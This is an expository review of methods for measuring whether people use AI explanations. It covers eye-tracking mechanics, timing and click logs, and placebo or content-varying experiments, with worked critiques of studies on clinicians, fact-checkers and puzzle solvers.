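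The gaze data make that unlikely. People spent a median of 18.8% of their viewing time on the part of the screen with the suggestions when there were no explanations, and 23.7% when there were. The shift plan's share fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But the explanations may simply have added text to read, which would raise that area's share of viewing time and lower the plan's. People may also have spent some of the extra time rereading the suggestions, because the study counted each suggestion and its explanation as a single area. The acceptance count could miss real use of the explanations, because it would stay the same if they persuaded people to accept one change and reject another.

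Gaze records include times as well as locations, so researchers can tell when people look at an explanation. A player who looks at the evidence only after answering can't have used it for that answer. If people look mainly when they disagree with the AI system, a designer could try hiding the explanation the rest of the time, much as Feng and Boyd-Graber proposed doing with highlights.

Dropping a panel that nobody views still needs a trial, because the panel's mere presence can raise accuracy, as in world B, or lower it, as in world C. The designer can use the gaze record to find a good candidate for removal, but not to predict how removing it will affect accuracy.

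### From a reflection to a fixation

A laboratory eye tracker shines invisible infrared light at the eye and films it. The light leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this reflection, and software works out the direction of gaze from their positions. The equipment can sit below a screen or in a pair of glasses. The glasses worn by the doctors in Nagendran's study had one camera facing the room and two filming the eyes. Webcam tracking estimates gaze from ordinary video of the user's face, without an infrared lamp, so people can take part from home.

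Eyes differ, so the researcher has to calibrate the tracker for each person. The person looks at a series of dots in known positions, and the software fits a formula that converts the camera's images into positions on the screen. The researcher can then show more dots and measure how far the estimates are from them. Once calibrated, the tracker records a stream of gaze samples, each with a time and a pair of coordinates. Cao and colleagues used a tracker that recorded 60 samples a second, or one about every 17 milliseconds.

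People reading a page don't slide their eyes smoothly along the lines. The eye rests on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second, then jumps to another and takes in very little on the way. Each rest is a fixation. Software has to find the fixations in the stream of samples, and one common method, the dispersion-threshold algorithm, looks for runs of samples that stay close together. The researcher chooses a minimum duration, say 100 milliseconds, and a maximum spread, say 1 degree. At 60 samples a second, the algorithm starts with six consecutive samples and calculates their spread,

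$$D = (x_{\max} - x_{\min}) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min}),$$

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical gaze positions in degrees. If D is above the maximum, the algorithm drops the earliest sample, takes in the next one and tries again. If D is within the maximum, a fixation has begun, and the algorithm keeps adding samples until one of them pushes D over the limit. It records the fixation's position as the average of the samples before that one, then starts afresh.

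Suppose the first six samples run from 10.0 to 10.4 degrees across and from 5.0 to 5.3 degrees down. Then D is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so these samples form a fixation. A seventh sample at 10.5 across, within the same vertical range, raises D to 0.8, which is still within the limit. The eighth is at 13.2 across, which would make D 3.5, so the fixation ended with the seventh sample and lasted about 117 milliseconds.

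A noisy recording can distort this, because a stray sample can split one long fixation into two short ones. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, warn that fixations may seem to get shorter as children grow older only because trackers record older children more cleanly. The same could happen in a study comparing experts with novices, or young radiologists with older ones who wear thick glasses. The amount of missing data can also differ between groups. In *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control*, children with and without ADHD had similar errors in measured gaze position, but the tracker lost significantly different amounts of data for each group.

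### From fixations to attention on a panel

To connect fixations with an explanation, the researcher draws boundaries around the parts of the screen that matter. Each bounded region is an area of interest. For the Quizbowl screen, these might be the question, the list of guesses and the evidence panel. Software can then count the fixations in each area and add up their durations. The usual summary is the dwell share,

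$$\text{dwell share} = \frac{\text{time fixating on one area}}{\text{time fixating on all the areas}}.$$

A player who spends 6 seconds on the question, 1.5 on the evidence and 0.5 on the guesses gives the evidence a dwell share of 1.5 / 8, or about 19%. The share depends on which areas are counted. Cao and colleagues divide time on the AI system's suggestion by the total time on the suggestion, the task image and the response grid, so time spent looking elsewhere doesn't count.

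Two people with the same dwell share may have behaved differently. One might read the evidence only once, while the other goes back and forth between the evidence and the question, presumably to compare them. Researchers therefore also count transitions, or moves of the gaze from one area to another. Cao and colleagues count each direction separately, distinguishing a move from the response grid to the suggestion from a move back.

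Large areas get more looks than small ones even when viewers have no interest in their content. Nagendran and colleagues correct for this by dividing an area's share of gaze by its share of the doctor's view. A panel that fills 20% of the view and gets 10% of the gaze has a ratio of 0.5, half of what random gaze would produce. A number on a screen that fills 1% of the view and gets 4% of the gaze has a ratio of 4. In their simulated ward, the ratio was 12.5 for the monitor showing the patient's vital signs, 6.5 for the screen with the AI system's output, 1.6 for the paper chart and 1.3 for the mannequin used as the patient. The four kinds of explanation on the AI screen had ratios between 3.3 and 6.1.

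The correction makes it possible to compare a big mannequin with a small panel, but a ratio above 1 is easy to reach. People don't look around at random, and almost any panel with writing on it will have a higher ratio than a blank wall. The correction also doesn't account for reading time. A doctor can read a heart rate in a moment but needs several seconds to read a paragraph of reasons, even if it turns out to be useless.

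### How small an explanation a tracker can pick out

Every eye tracker has some error, which researchers report as an angle at the eye. On a screen at distance d, an error of θ degrees puts the estimated gaze point about d × tan θ from the true one. At 60 cm, a normal distance for a desktop screen, an error of one degree is 60 × tan 1° ≈ 1.05 cm.

Niehorster and colleagues put the error of ordinary video-based laboratory trackers at about half a degree, or 0.5 cm at that distance. *The Tobii Pro Spectrum* reports similar average errors for two well-known laboratory trackers, 0.35 to 0.39 degrees for the EyeLink and 0.47 to 0.71 degrees for the Spectrum, depending on the settings. These errors equal 0.4 to 0.7 cm on the screen. With errors this small, it is easy to tell which panel a user is looking at if there is a gap between the panels. In ordinary text, where the lines are about half a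 centimetre apart, the same error may put a fixation on the wrong line. These figures are averages, and the error for some people is much larger.

Highlighting is hard to study even with a good eye tracker. A six-letter word might be 1.2 cm wide, so an error of half a centimetre can easily cause a fixation on a highlighted word to be recorded on its neighbour. A researcher can enlarge and space out the text, but that changes the explanation.

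Glasses are less accurate. In one study that Niehorster and colleagues describe, wearable trackers had errors of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees, which would be 1.8 to 3.5 cm on a screen 60 cm away. The study measured eye contact between people sitting 1.5 metres apart. At that distance, the eyes and mouth are less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers counted a look anywhere on the face as eye contact. In the nurse-scheduling study, the explanation was printed directly under the suggestion. With errors of that size, a separate area for each line of explanation would often include looks at the suggestion above it.

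Webcam accuracy is harder to express in centimetres. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used recordings made with WebGazer, which tracks gaze through a browser. During calibration, WebGazer scores its own accuracy as a percentage, where higher is better. The median score was 23.6% for the English-language participants, 34.6% for the Spanish and 41.7% for the German. Language shouldn't affect webcam tracking, so these differences presumably come from the participants' equipment and surroundings.

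Brandl and colleagues used webcam recordings of people searching short texts for the answer to a question, and tested whether the words containing the answer attracted more gaze than the other words. Their score can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen answer word gets more gaze than a randomly chosen word from the rest of the text, so guessing would score 50%. After they averaged the gaze of everyone who read each text, the mean scores were around 60% for English and Spanish and around 70% for German. Webcam data can therefore give some information about which words a group of people looked at, but they are poor evidence that a particular person read a particular word. They should be better at showing which of several large panels someone looked at, as long as the panels are far enough apart. If a webcam's error were 4 degrees, for example, the recorded gaze could be 4.2 cm from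 the right place, which might be in the next panel.

Eye trackers also don't work for everyone. Nagendran and colleagues had to exclude some doctors because the glasses didn't reliably detect their pupils. If a tracker fails to detect someone's eyes for a few seconds, the recording will show no look at the explanation during that time, even if the person was looking at it. A researcher who claims that someone never looked must therefore report how much of the recording is missing.

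### Clocks, clicks and the mouse

Times, clicks and mouse movements are cheaper to record than eye movements and need no camera. Two online studies from 2025 show how much we can learn from them.

Spillner and colleagues analysed data from 283 people, each of whom judged fifteen students. After making a first choice, 72 people saw the AI system's suggestion with no explanation, 74 saw it with the important facts highlighted in the student's data, 74 with a text and 63 with a bar chart. All three explanations showed how much each fact about the student counted. Timing ran from when the suggestion appeared to the final choice, so it also covered reading the suggestion, thinking and clicking. The short times they reported are therefore upper limits on how long people spent reading the explanation. A short time is good evidence that somebody didn't read a long text carefully, but a long time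 doesn't establish close reading, because the person may have hesitated or taken a break.

People took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. Many of them must have been doing something with the explanations, although the text and bar charts came from a later round with a rebuilt AI system, so the groups aren't perfectly comparable. People also took about half as long when the AI system agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. A designer might use an eye tracker to look for this kind of pattern, but measuring response times was enough to find it.

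Time measurements can't show what people did with the extra time. Participants with no experience of AI switched to the AI system's answer particularly often when it came with a text explanation. They did so in 76.7% of the cases where they were wrong and the system was right, and almost as often (73.3%) where they were right and the system was wrong. They may have read bad reasons and believed them, or they may have seen a dense block of text and accepted the answer without reading it. Gaze data could help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether their eyes moved along the lines or only landed on the top of the text.

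*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used clicks to measure how often people looked up explanations. Its 810 volunteers each judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. They could answer at once, or click to see what ChatGPT had decided and then click again to see its explanation, which was under four sentences long. On average, people looked up the decision for 30% of the statements and the explanation for 23%. For the other 77%, the explanation was never on the screen, so we know that people didn't use it. A click log can show this with more certainty than an eye tracker can. People might have read more of the explanations if they had already been on display, because even a small effort puts people off.

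After opening an explanation, people took an average of 14 seconds to give their final answer. Mei and colleagues had also given them a questionnaire about how they make decisions. People spent 0.40 seconds less for each point they scored on a 12-point scale of the tendency to leave decisions to others. They spent 0.53 seconds more for each point on the tendency to gather information thoroughly before deciding. Mei and colleagues see the longer times as a sign of closer scrutiny. That is a natural interpretation, but these times also include any thinking before the final answer, and a careful person may read quickly and then think for a long time. The effects are also small. Together with age, education and the other personal characteristics in the model, the two tendencies account for about 2% of the variation in time.

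Clicks have the same weakness as looks when researchers compare people who consulted the AI system with people who didn't. When ChatGPT's decision was wrong, participants who consulted it were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who hadn't. The wrong advice surely misled some of them, but people are also more likely to consult ChatGPT about a statement when they don't know the answer, and they would have got more of those statements wrong anyway.

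Mouse movements are the least direct of these records. People can read a whole page without touching the mouse, or leave the pointer on an explanation while they read something else. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis* (2025) compares mouse and eye tracking on news pages. The places people looked first matched the regions that stood out in the mouse data, but eye tracking better captured what held their attention as they read on. The paper recommends using mouse data as a supplement to eye tracking. Sustained reading matters more for explanations than what catches the eye first, so a study that recorded only the mouse would miss the more important part.

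### Users who know about the tracker

People can forget that a website is timing them more easily than they can forget camera glasses or a calibration routine. Spillner and colleagues ask, but do not test, how researchers could measure which parts of an explanation people look at without making them aware of it, as asking them to install eye-tracking software would. Secret recording would avoid this problem, but filming people's eyes without their consent is hard to defend, and in a real hospital the cameras would also record patients.

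People who know their eyes are being tracked may be more diligent and look at the explanation more often than they normally would. If so, a panel they ignore in the laboratory will very likely go unread in ordinary use, but one they look at often may get far fewer looks at work. The tracker could also change the effect of showing the explanation, because more diligent users may get more out of it. Researchers can check for this by tracking a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves on accuracy and decision time, which the software can log for everyone.

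## The case for changing the explanation instead of watching the user

An explanation was used if different content would have changed the decision or its probability, so researchers can test for use without eye tracking. They keep the case and the AI system's answer the same, change the explanation's content for a random half of the users, and check whether that half decides differently. If just as many Quizbowl players answered "Civil Disobedience" early when shown a passage about another writer, the content of the Thoreau passage couldn't be the reason for the early answers, however long players looked at it.

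Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the explanation, so the comparison is as sound as the one used to measure the effect of showing an explanation at all. How to interpret a difference between the versions depends on what else changes along with the content, and some popular designs change several things at once.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the case. Researchers compare people who see the placebo with people who see the real explanation. Both groups see something that looks like an explanation, so any difference between them should come from the information in the real one.

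*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) takes the idea from an experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library copying machine. A researcher with a few pages to copy asked people at the machine for permission to go first. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed. This rose to 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

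Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock-up app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. The mother liked salad least, but the app recommended it for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got real explanations of what the app calculated and how certain it was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four in each of the other two groups did.

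With groups of ten, a gap as wide as four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The matching counts of four don't show that placebos and real explanations are equally persuasive either. The placebo also had some content, because it included the claim that people would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may well have used that claim.

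*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports a larger test, with 80 participants in each group. Each participant judged whether twenty hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Several groups saw the predictions of a simple classifier with 87% accuracy. One of these groups also saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the classifier, and another saw ten random words shaded. People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, a highly significant difference. Even the random heatmap made people follow the prediction more often than no shading did.

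Apart from sampling error, at least 5.3% of the decisions depended on which words the heatmap shaded. That meets the definition of use, but it doesn't show what people did with the words. They may have checked the shaded words for signs of a fake, or they may have noticed that the words looked sensible and trusted the machine more, which wouldn't help them catch its mistakes.

The accuracy figures fit the second possibility. If people follow an 87% accurate classifier on an extra 5.3% of reviews, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy rises by 5.3 × (0.87 − 0.13), or about 3.9 points. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, which appears to use the same experiment, found a 3-point accuracy gap between real and random heatmaps, which is no more than following the classifier indiscriminately would produce. People shown the real heatmap also didn't follow right predictions significantly more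 often than wrong ones.

### Two points out of six

Suppose people get 60% of questions right with no explanation, 64% with a placebo and 66% with the real explanation. The effect of showing the real explanation then splits into two parts:

$$66 - 60 = (66 - 64) + (64 - 60)$$

Displaying an explanation adds 4 points regardless of its content, and the content adds the other 2, a third of the gain. This split is correct only if the placebo reproduces every effect of the real explanation except that of its content. It has to make people just as careful, trusting and distracted, and take as much of their time.

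Small failures here can change the estimates a lot. Suppose some people notice that the placebo is nonsense, and their annoyance lowers the group's accuracy by a point. Without that harm, the placebo group would have scored 65%, so the display adds 5 points and the content only 1. Or suppose the placebo is shorter than the real explanation and leaves people more time for the question, which raises their accuracy by a point. Then the display and the content each add 3 points.

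A display can raise scores without informing anyone, as in world B, if people do better just because they believe they have help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt (2023)*, participants who worked with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers had told them to expect the system to perform poorly. The experiment faked the whole AI system, so it doesn't measure the placebo effect of an explanation alone.

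A placebo group also requires a larger study. A researcher needs about 1,000 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 66%, and about 9,000 for the gap between 64% and 66%.

Cost may be one reason why studies leave the placebo out. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written reasons. The reasons raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the system's overall verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among people who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.

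The reasons seem to have worked by making people more likely to follow the advice. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with reasons and 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Text with no useful information might have had the same effect. Mishra and colleagues calculate that their experiment could reliably detect a difference of 3.7 points between the two halves of the sample. To detect a 2-point effect of the reasons' content between groups of equal size, they would have needed more than 800 people.

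### Same case, same answer, different reasons

Researchers don't need to find a neutral placebo if they compare two informative explanations. Everyone sees the same case and the same answer from the AI system, but one group reads explanation A and the other reads explanation B. The difference between the groups measures the effect of replacing B with A, but not how much either explanation adds compared with having none.

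In their paper on the plates of food, Buçinca and colleagues describe a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which everyone judged the same biased model. Some people saw truthful explanations that revealed the bias, and others saw misleading ones. Participants trusted the model almost ten times more with the misleading explanations. The presence of an explanation can't account for this difference, because both groups had one. But the study measured trust, so we can't tell from it how many decisions the explanations would have changed.

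*Show me the evidence (2026)* tests a subtler contrast in a fact-checking experiment. One group learned which parts of the evidence had most affected the AI system's verdict, a second learned which parts had most affected its certainty, and a third got no explanation. Each participant saw right and wrong advice, given with high and low certainty. If people in the second group use the content of their explanation, their decisions should depend more on the system's certainty than the first group's do. A general increase in trust would look much the same in both groups. Participants also reported which information they had based each decision on, so their reports can be compared with how changing the explanation's content affected their decisions.

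An explanation's content can change decisions without changing overall accuracy. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, 693 people judged whether texts were written by a person or an AI system. Different groups read explanations produced by different methods for the same 678 texts. In a pilot, the explanations from some methods seemed to favour the answer "human". Such explanations could raise accuracy on human texts and lower it by as much on AI texts, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The study's statistical model therefore allows each method's effect to differ between the two kinds of text.

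Mishra and colleagues found that people responded to content that could not help them. They chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed or disagreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right. Showing the separate verdicts still made people follow the advice more when the verdicts agreed, and had no effect when they disagreed. An extra panel that people never read should have had the same effect in both cases. The two cases used different cars, so the comparison did not change the content alone, but it is fairly good evidence that people read the verdicts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

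### Longer explanations of the same answer

With a language model, it is easy to change how an explanation is written while keeping the answer fixed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. The explanations came in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). Each person saw a question only once, in one of these versions, and the researchers balanced the versions across people.

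The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that the average chance of a right answer getting a higher rating than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models they used (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, and readers might get more from a newer model's explanations.

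This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, because a longer explanation also makes more claims. It might have persuaded people with its arguments rather than its length. But if those arguments didn't help people spot errors, they were no more useful than padding.

The wording of the confidence statement also had a strong effect, and this effect could be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings separated right from wrong answers better than with the default explanations. On the exam questions, people also gave their own answers, and the accuracy of those answers didn't improve. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so even when they doubted the model they had no better answer to give. Anyone who measured use only by accuracy would have missed the effect on people's ratings.

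A placebo should be about as long as the real explanation and sound just as confident. In Eiband and colleagues' app, most of the real explanations were longer than the placebos, so any difference between the groups could have come from length.

### Reasons without the answer

Some researchers hide the AI system's answer so that people can't simply follow it, then compare people who see only the explanation with people who get no help. The difference measures how much the explanation can help people when they have to reach the answer themselves.

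Lai and Tan's participants were right about 51.1% of the reviews without any help, which is close to guessing. A heatmap without the prediction raised their accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. Accuracy was 61.9% with the prediction alone and 72.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. That the heatmap added more than 10 points when people could see the prediction, but only a little when they couldn't, suggests that most of its benefit came from making people follow the prediction. Even the small gain may have depended on the training reviews that everyone saw first. One participant had learned from them that fake reviews were full of "My's" and "I's", and looked for the same pattern.

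Hiding the answer is hard because explanations tend to reveal it. Lai and Tan shaded every important word in the same colour, so people couldn't tell which words pointed to "fake". The Thoreau passage would reveal too much for this design, which works best when the reader still has to reason from the explanation to the answer.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used a task of this kind. People saw two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. In one experiment, with 221 people, a simulated AI system offered only a fact, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and people had to work out which answer it supported. Each fact applied to three questions. People answered the first before getting any help, the second with help, and the third later, without help, to test what they had learned.

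Gajos and Mamykina score improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

$$c = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

Someone who goes from 50% to 71% right has gained 0.21 of a possible 0.50, so c is 0.42. For people who get worse, the change is divided by their first score. With the explanation on the screen, the average improvement was 0.422, compared with 0.158 on facts for which people were told only whether they had answered correctly.

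Taking the explanation away afterwards makes the result more informative. On the later questions, the improvement was 0.342 for facts that the AI system had explained and 0.138 for the others. This difference measures what people took in and remembered. Because nobody could get the later questions right by copying, many people must have read and understood the explanations.

In another experiment, with 251 people, the AI system gave a recommendation together with the explanation. People did much better with this help (0.341, against 0.167 without it). But on the later questions, the improvement was 0.206 for the facts the AI system had explained and 0.189 for the others, which isn't a significant difference. Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people who already had the answer didn't engage deeply with the reasons. If they are right, most of the immediate gain came from the recommendation, and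 a researcher who measured only that gain could have credited it to the explanation.

The two arrangements ran in separate experiments, so people weren't randomly assigned to get a recommendation or not. Most people in the experiment with recommendations were unpaid volunteers, while most of those who saw only explanations were paid. That probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gajos and Mamykina repeated the explanation-only experiment with volunteers and got the same result. The layout is a more serious worry, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone, but to the recommended answer when there was one. People can also use a fact for one decision and then forget it, so the lack of learning doesn't prove that they ignored the explanations.

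### Making people wait, click or look

Researchers can also leave the explanation unchanged and control when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and showed how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The system failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking for them, waiting 30 seconds or making a first choice.

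When the AI system was wrong, people picked out the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, 27% if they had restricted access, and 49% if they had no AI help. Across all the meals, accuracy on this part of the task was almost the same with immediate and restricted access (56% and 57%).

Buçinca and colleagues made people wait or ask for the suggestion and the explanation together, so the difference they found is the effect of delaying both. It does not show that people read the explanations more carefully, because they may simply have had time to form their own view. Gajos and Mamykina suggest something similar, and their experiment with 268 people offers some support. Participants made a choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation. The advice improved their final choices, but on later unaided questions they did no better than on facts for which they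 had received no advice. To find out what the explanation contributes, a researcher would have to leave the suggestion on the screen, delay only the explanation, and include a group that waits equally long for a placebo explanation.

In *Your eyes explain everything*, Millecamp, Willemot and Verbert (2021) asked 46 participants to make a playlist from recommended songs. Depending on the version, an explanation faded in when participants clicked on a song, held the mouse over it or looked at it for 300 milliseconds. The three versions scored 79.5, 81.6 and 77.5 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, with no significant difference. They tested the gaze version in person and the others online, asked only for ratings, and had no group without explanations. The study therefore does not show whether explanations affected decisions. The gaze data also did not show who had read the explanations,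 because the eye tracker responded to looks at the song, and the explanation appeared elsewhere on the screen.

### When people see through the placebo

The main objection to placebos is that people may find them misleading or see through them, in which case the placebo group differs from the other in more than missing information. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people tried to tell winning from losing Eurovision songs with an AI system's help. Fewer people followed the system when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Lai and Tan's random heatmap had the opposite effect, so we can't assume which way a placebo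 will influence people.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using more than one placebo, such as a vague but true sentence and a real explanation borrowed from a similar case. If both give 64%, the estimate that the content added 2 points looks fairly safe. If one gives 64% and the other 58%, at least one of them has an effect beyond filling the space. Asking people afterwards whether they noticed anything odd would also help, as long as the researchers don't drop those who did. People with a real explanation have nothing odd to notice, so only the placebo group would lose its most attentive readers, making the groups unequal.

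A study can avoid nonsense explanations by comparing two informative ones. Misleading explanations should be tested only in quizzes and simulations, because nobody should give a doctor false reasons about a real patient. This again raises the worry that people behave differently at work.

### Who used the explanation

Supporters of eye tracking can also object that changing the explanation gives only an average effect. The 2 points in the worked example are a net figure, like the effect of showing the explanation. The content may have corrected two answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or corrected 36 and spoiled 34. Anywhere from 2% to 70% of answers could therefore have depended on the content, and we can't tell which ones.

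Researchers can partly answer this by comparing groups of people using traits that the explanation can't affect. Gajos and Mamykina asked participants how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among people who saw only the explanation, those who enjoyed it more improved by 0.388 on the later questions, compared with 0.255 for the rest. The two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback, so the difference probably has to do with how they treated the AI system's explanations. This comparison shows which kind of person tends to use an explanation, but not whether a particular person used it.

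Researchers can get a better measure of use by varying the explanation's content and hiding it until the user opens it. Suppose every question has the same "Why?" button, and the software randomly chooses for each question whether clicking it shows the real explanation or a placebo. People decide whether to click before they know which version they will get, so those who click differ between the two groups only by chance. The researcher can therefore fairly limit the comparison to answers given after a click. If people click on 30% of questions, and the content can't affect the rest, a difference of 2 points overall means a difference of about 6.7 points where people opened the explanation. A panel that stays blurred until someone looks at it would allow the same comparison without the click.

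## What eye-tracking studies of AI advice and explanations have found

Six experiments published since 2022 recorded where people looked while an AI system advised them. None shows that looking at an explanation changed a decision. To show that, researchers would have to count looks at the explanation itself and relate them to the same people's decisions. They would also have to rule out a common cause, such as a hard case that makes people both look around more and doubt the advice.

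### Coloured cubes and a correlation of 0.19

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether gaze could measure reliance on advice. Participants saw a picture of a structure built from 15 coloured cubes and coloured in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or below. After they had clicked on four squares, an AI system's version of the grid appeared beside the picture, without any explanation. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three AI systems. One was always right, one made a small mistake in four of the ten puzzles, and one got about half the squares wrong. Cao and Huang recruited 42 people but excluded seven because two left the room and five moved out of the tracker's range. That left 347 puzzles from 35 people.

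The study measured gaze by dwell share, the share of their time that people spent looking at the AI system's grid. People with a higher dwell share gave final answers that matched the grid more closely, with a correlation of 0.19 both for views from above and for views from below. Cao and Huang call this strong, but a correlation of 0.19 means that the two measures have only about 4% of their variation in common (0.19² ≈ 0.04).

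Some of that 4% is probably not an effect of looking. People whose AI system was always right matched 98% of its squares, compared with 55% for people with the worst one, and they also looked at it slightly more. Pooling the groups therefore produces a positive correlation (somewhat under 0.1, by a rough calculation from the published averages) even if looking made no difference to anyone. People can also match a perfect AI system without looking at it, by solving the puzzle themselves. In the practice round, they got 99% of the squares right on views from above with no help. The significance tests treat the 347 puzzles as independent, although each person contributed about ten, so the evidence for a correlation is weaker than it seems.

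The randomised comparison is better evidence, and it doesn't support using gaze to measure reliance. The group with the perfect AI system accepted nearly everything, while the group with the worst one rejected almost half, a 43-point difference in agreement. Dwell share didn't differ significantly between the three groups. With only 10 to 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in dwell share, but it would have been hard to tell from the gaze data alone how much agreement differed.

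Dwell share rose with people's own ratings of how much they had relied on the suggestion (correlations of 0.30 and 0.37), but not with how much they trusted it (0.07 and 0.04). Participants' descriptions of their strategies suggest why looking and agreeing were only loosely connected. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI system, 18 said something like finishing the puzzle alone and then comparing answers. This comparison takes time whether or not the answers match. Another participant copied the orientation of the suggested grid but chose the colours independently, because some of the AI system's colours looked wrong. That person used the advice, but the agreement score counts only squares that ended up the same.

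Even a reliable link between gaze and decisions might hold only for advice of a certain quality. In *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 54 people judge whether factual claims were true. Each person read twelve claims with supporting evidence: four without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers wrote correct and incorrect advice for every claim and matched the two versions in length and format, so that they differed only in what they said. Both kinds of advice made people more confident. Correct advice also lowered the mental effort they reported and made their looking more efficient.

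Sun and colleagues then trained software to predict, from a person's eye movements and pupil size, whether that person would report high confidence, report high mental effort, or answer correctly. They tested it on each participant in turn after training it on all the others. The gaze features that worked best with correct advice differed from those that worked best with incorrect advice or no advice. Software trained on all the trials together didn't work consistently across the three situations.

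One remedy they tried was to train a separate model for each situation and send each new trial to the matching model. That works in an experiment, where the researchers know which advice is wrong. A user deciding whether to believe an AI system doesn't have that information, and neither does the eye-tracking software. The study also treated the whole advice panel as one area, so its gaze data show how people looked at the advice as a whole, not at the reasons for it.

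### The doses doctors refused

In an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 19 intensive-care doctors each examined six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A 60-inch screen by the bed then showed the doses an AI system recommended, with a different explanation in each of its four corners, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. One explanation described in words how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in the risk of death, the five pieces of patient data that mattered most, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

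The researchers invented the recommended doses themselves rather than using a real AI system. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low. The patients with unsafe recommendations varied from doctor to doctor, but the first recommendation was always safe.

Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the doses were unsafe and 704 when they were safe, a rise of 37%. The fixed first trial probably doesn't explain this, because people tend to look around a screen they haven't seen before, which would have raised the count for safe doses. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended doses. Doctors made an average of 94 fixations on the explanations when the doses were unsafe and 75 when they were safe, but the difference wasn't significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that there was no clear sign that doctors turned to the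 explanations when the advice was dangerous.

But 94 is 25% more than 75. If we treat the two averages as independent, the published margins of error put the true difference between about −4 and 42 fixations. When the doses were unsafe, the doctors may have looked at the explanations slightly less or over 50% more. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to settle this. They also compared the averages as if they came from separate groups of doctors. Every doctor saw both safe and unsafe doses, so comparing each doctor's own results for the two would probably have given a more precise answer.

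*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same experiment, reports the doctors' decisions. It covers all 38 participants, including the 19 without usable gaze data. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. They didn't look back at the patient's chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more after seeing unsafe doses than after safe ones.

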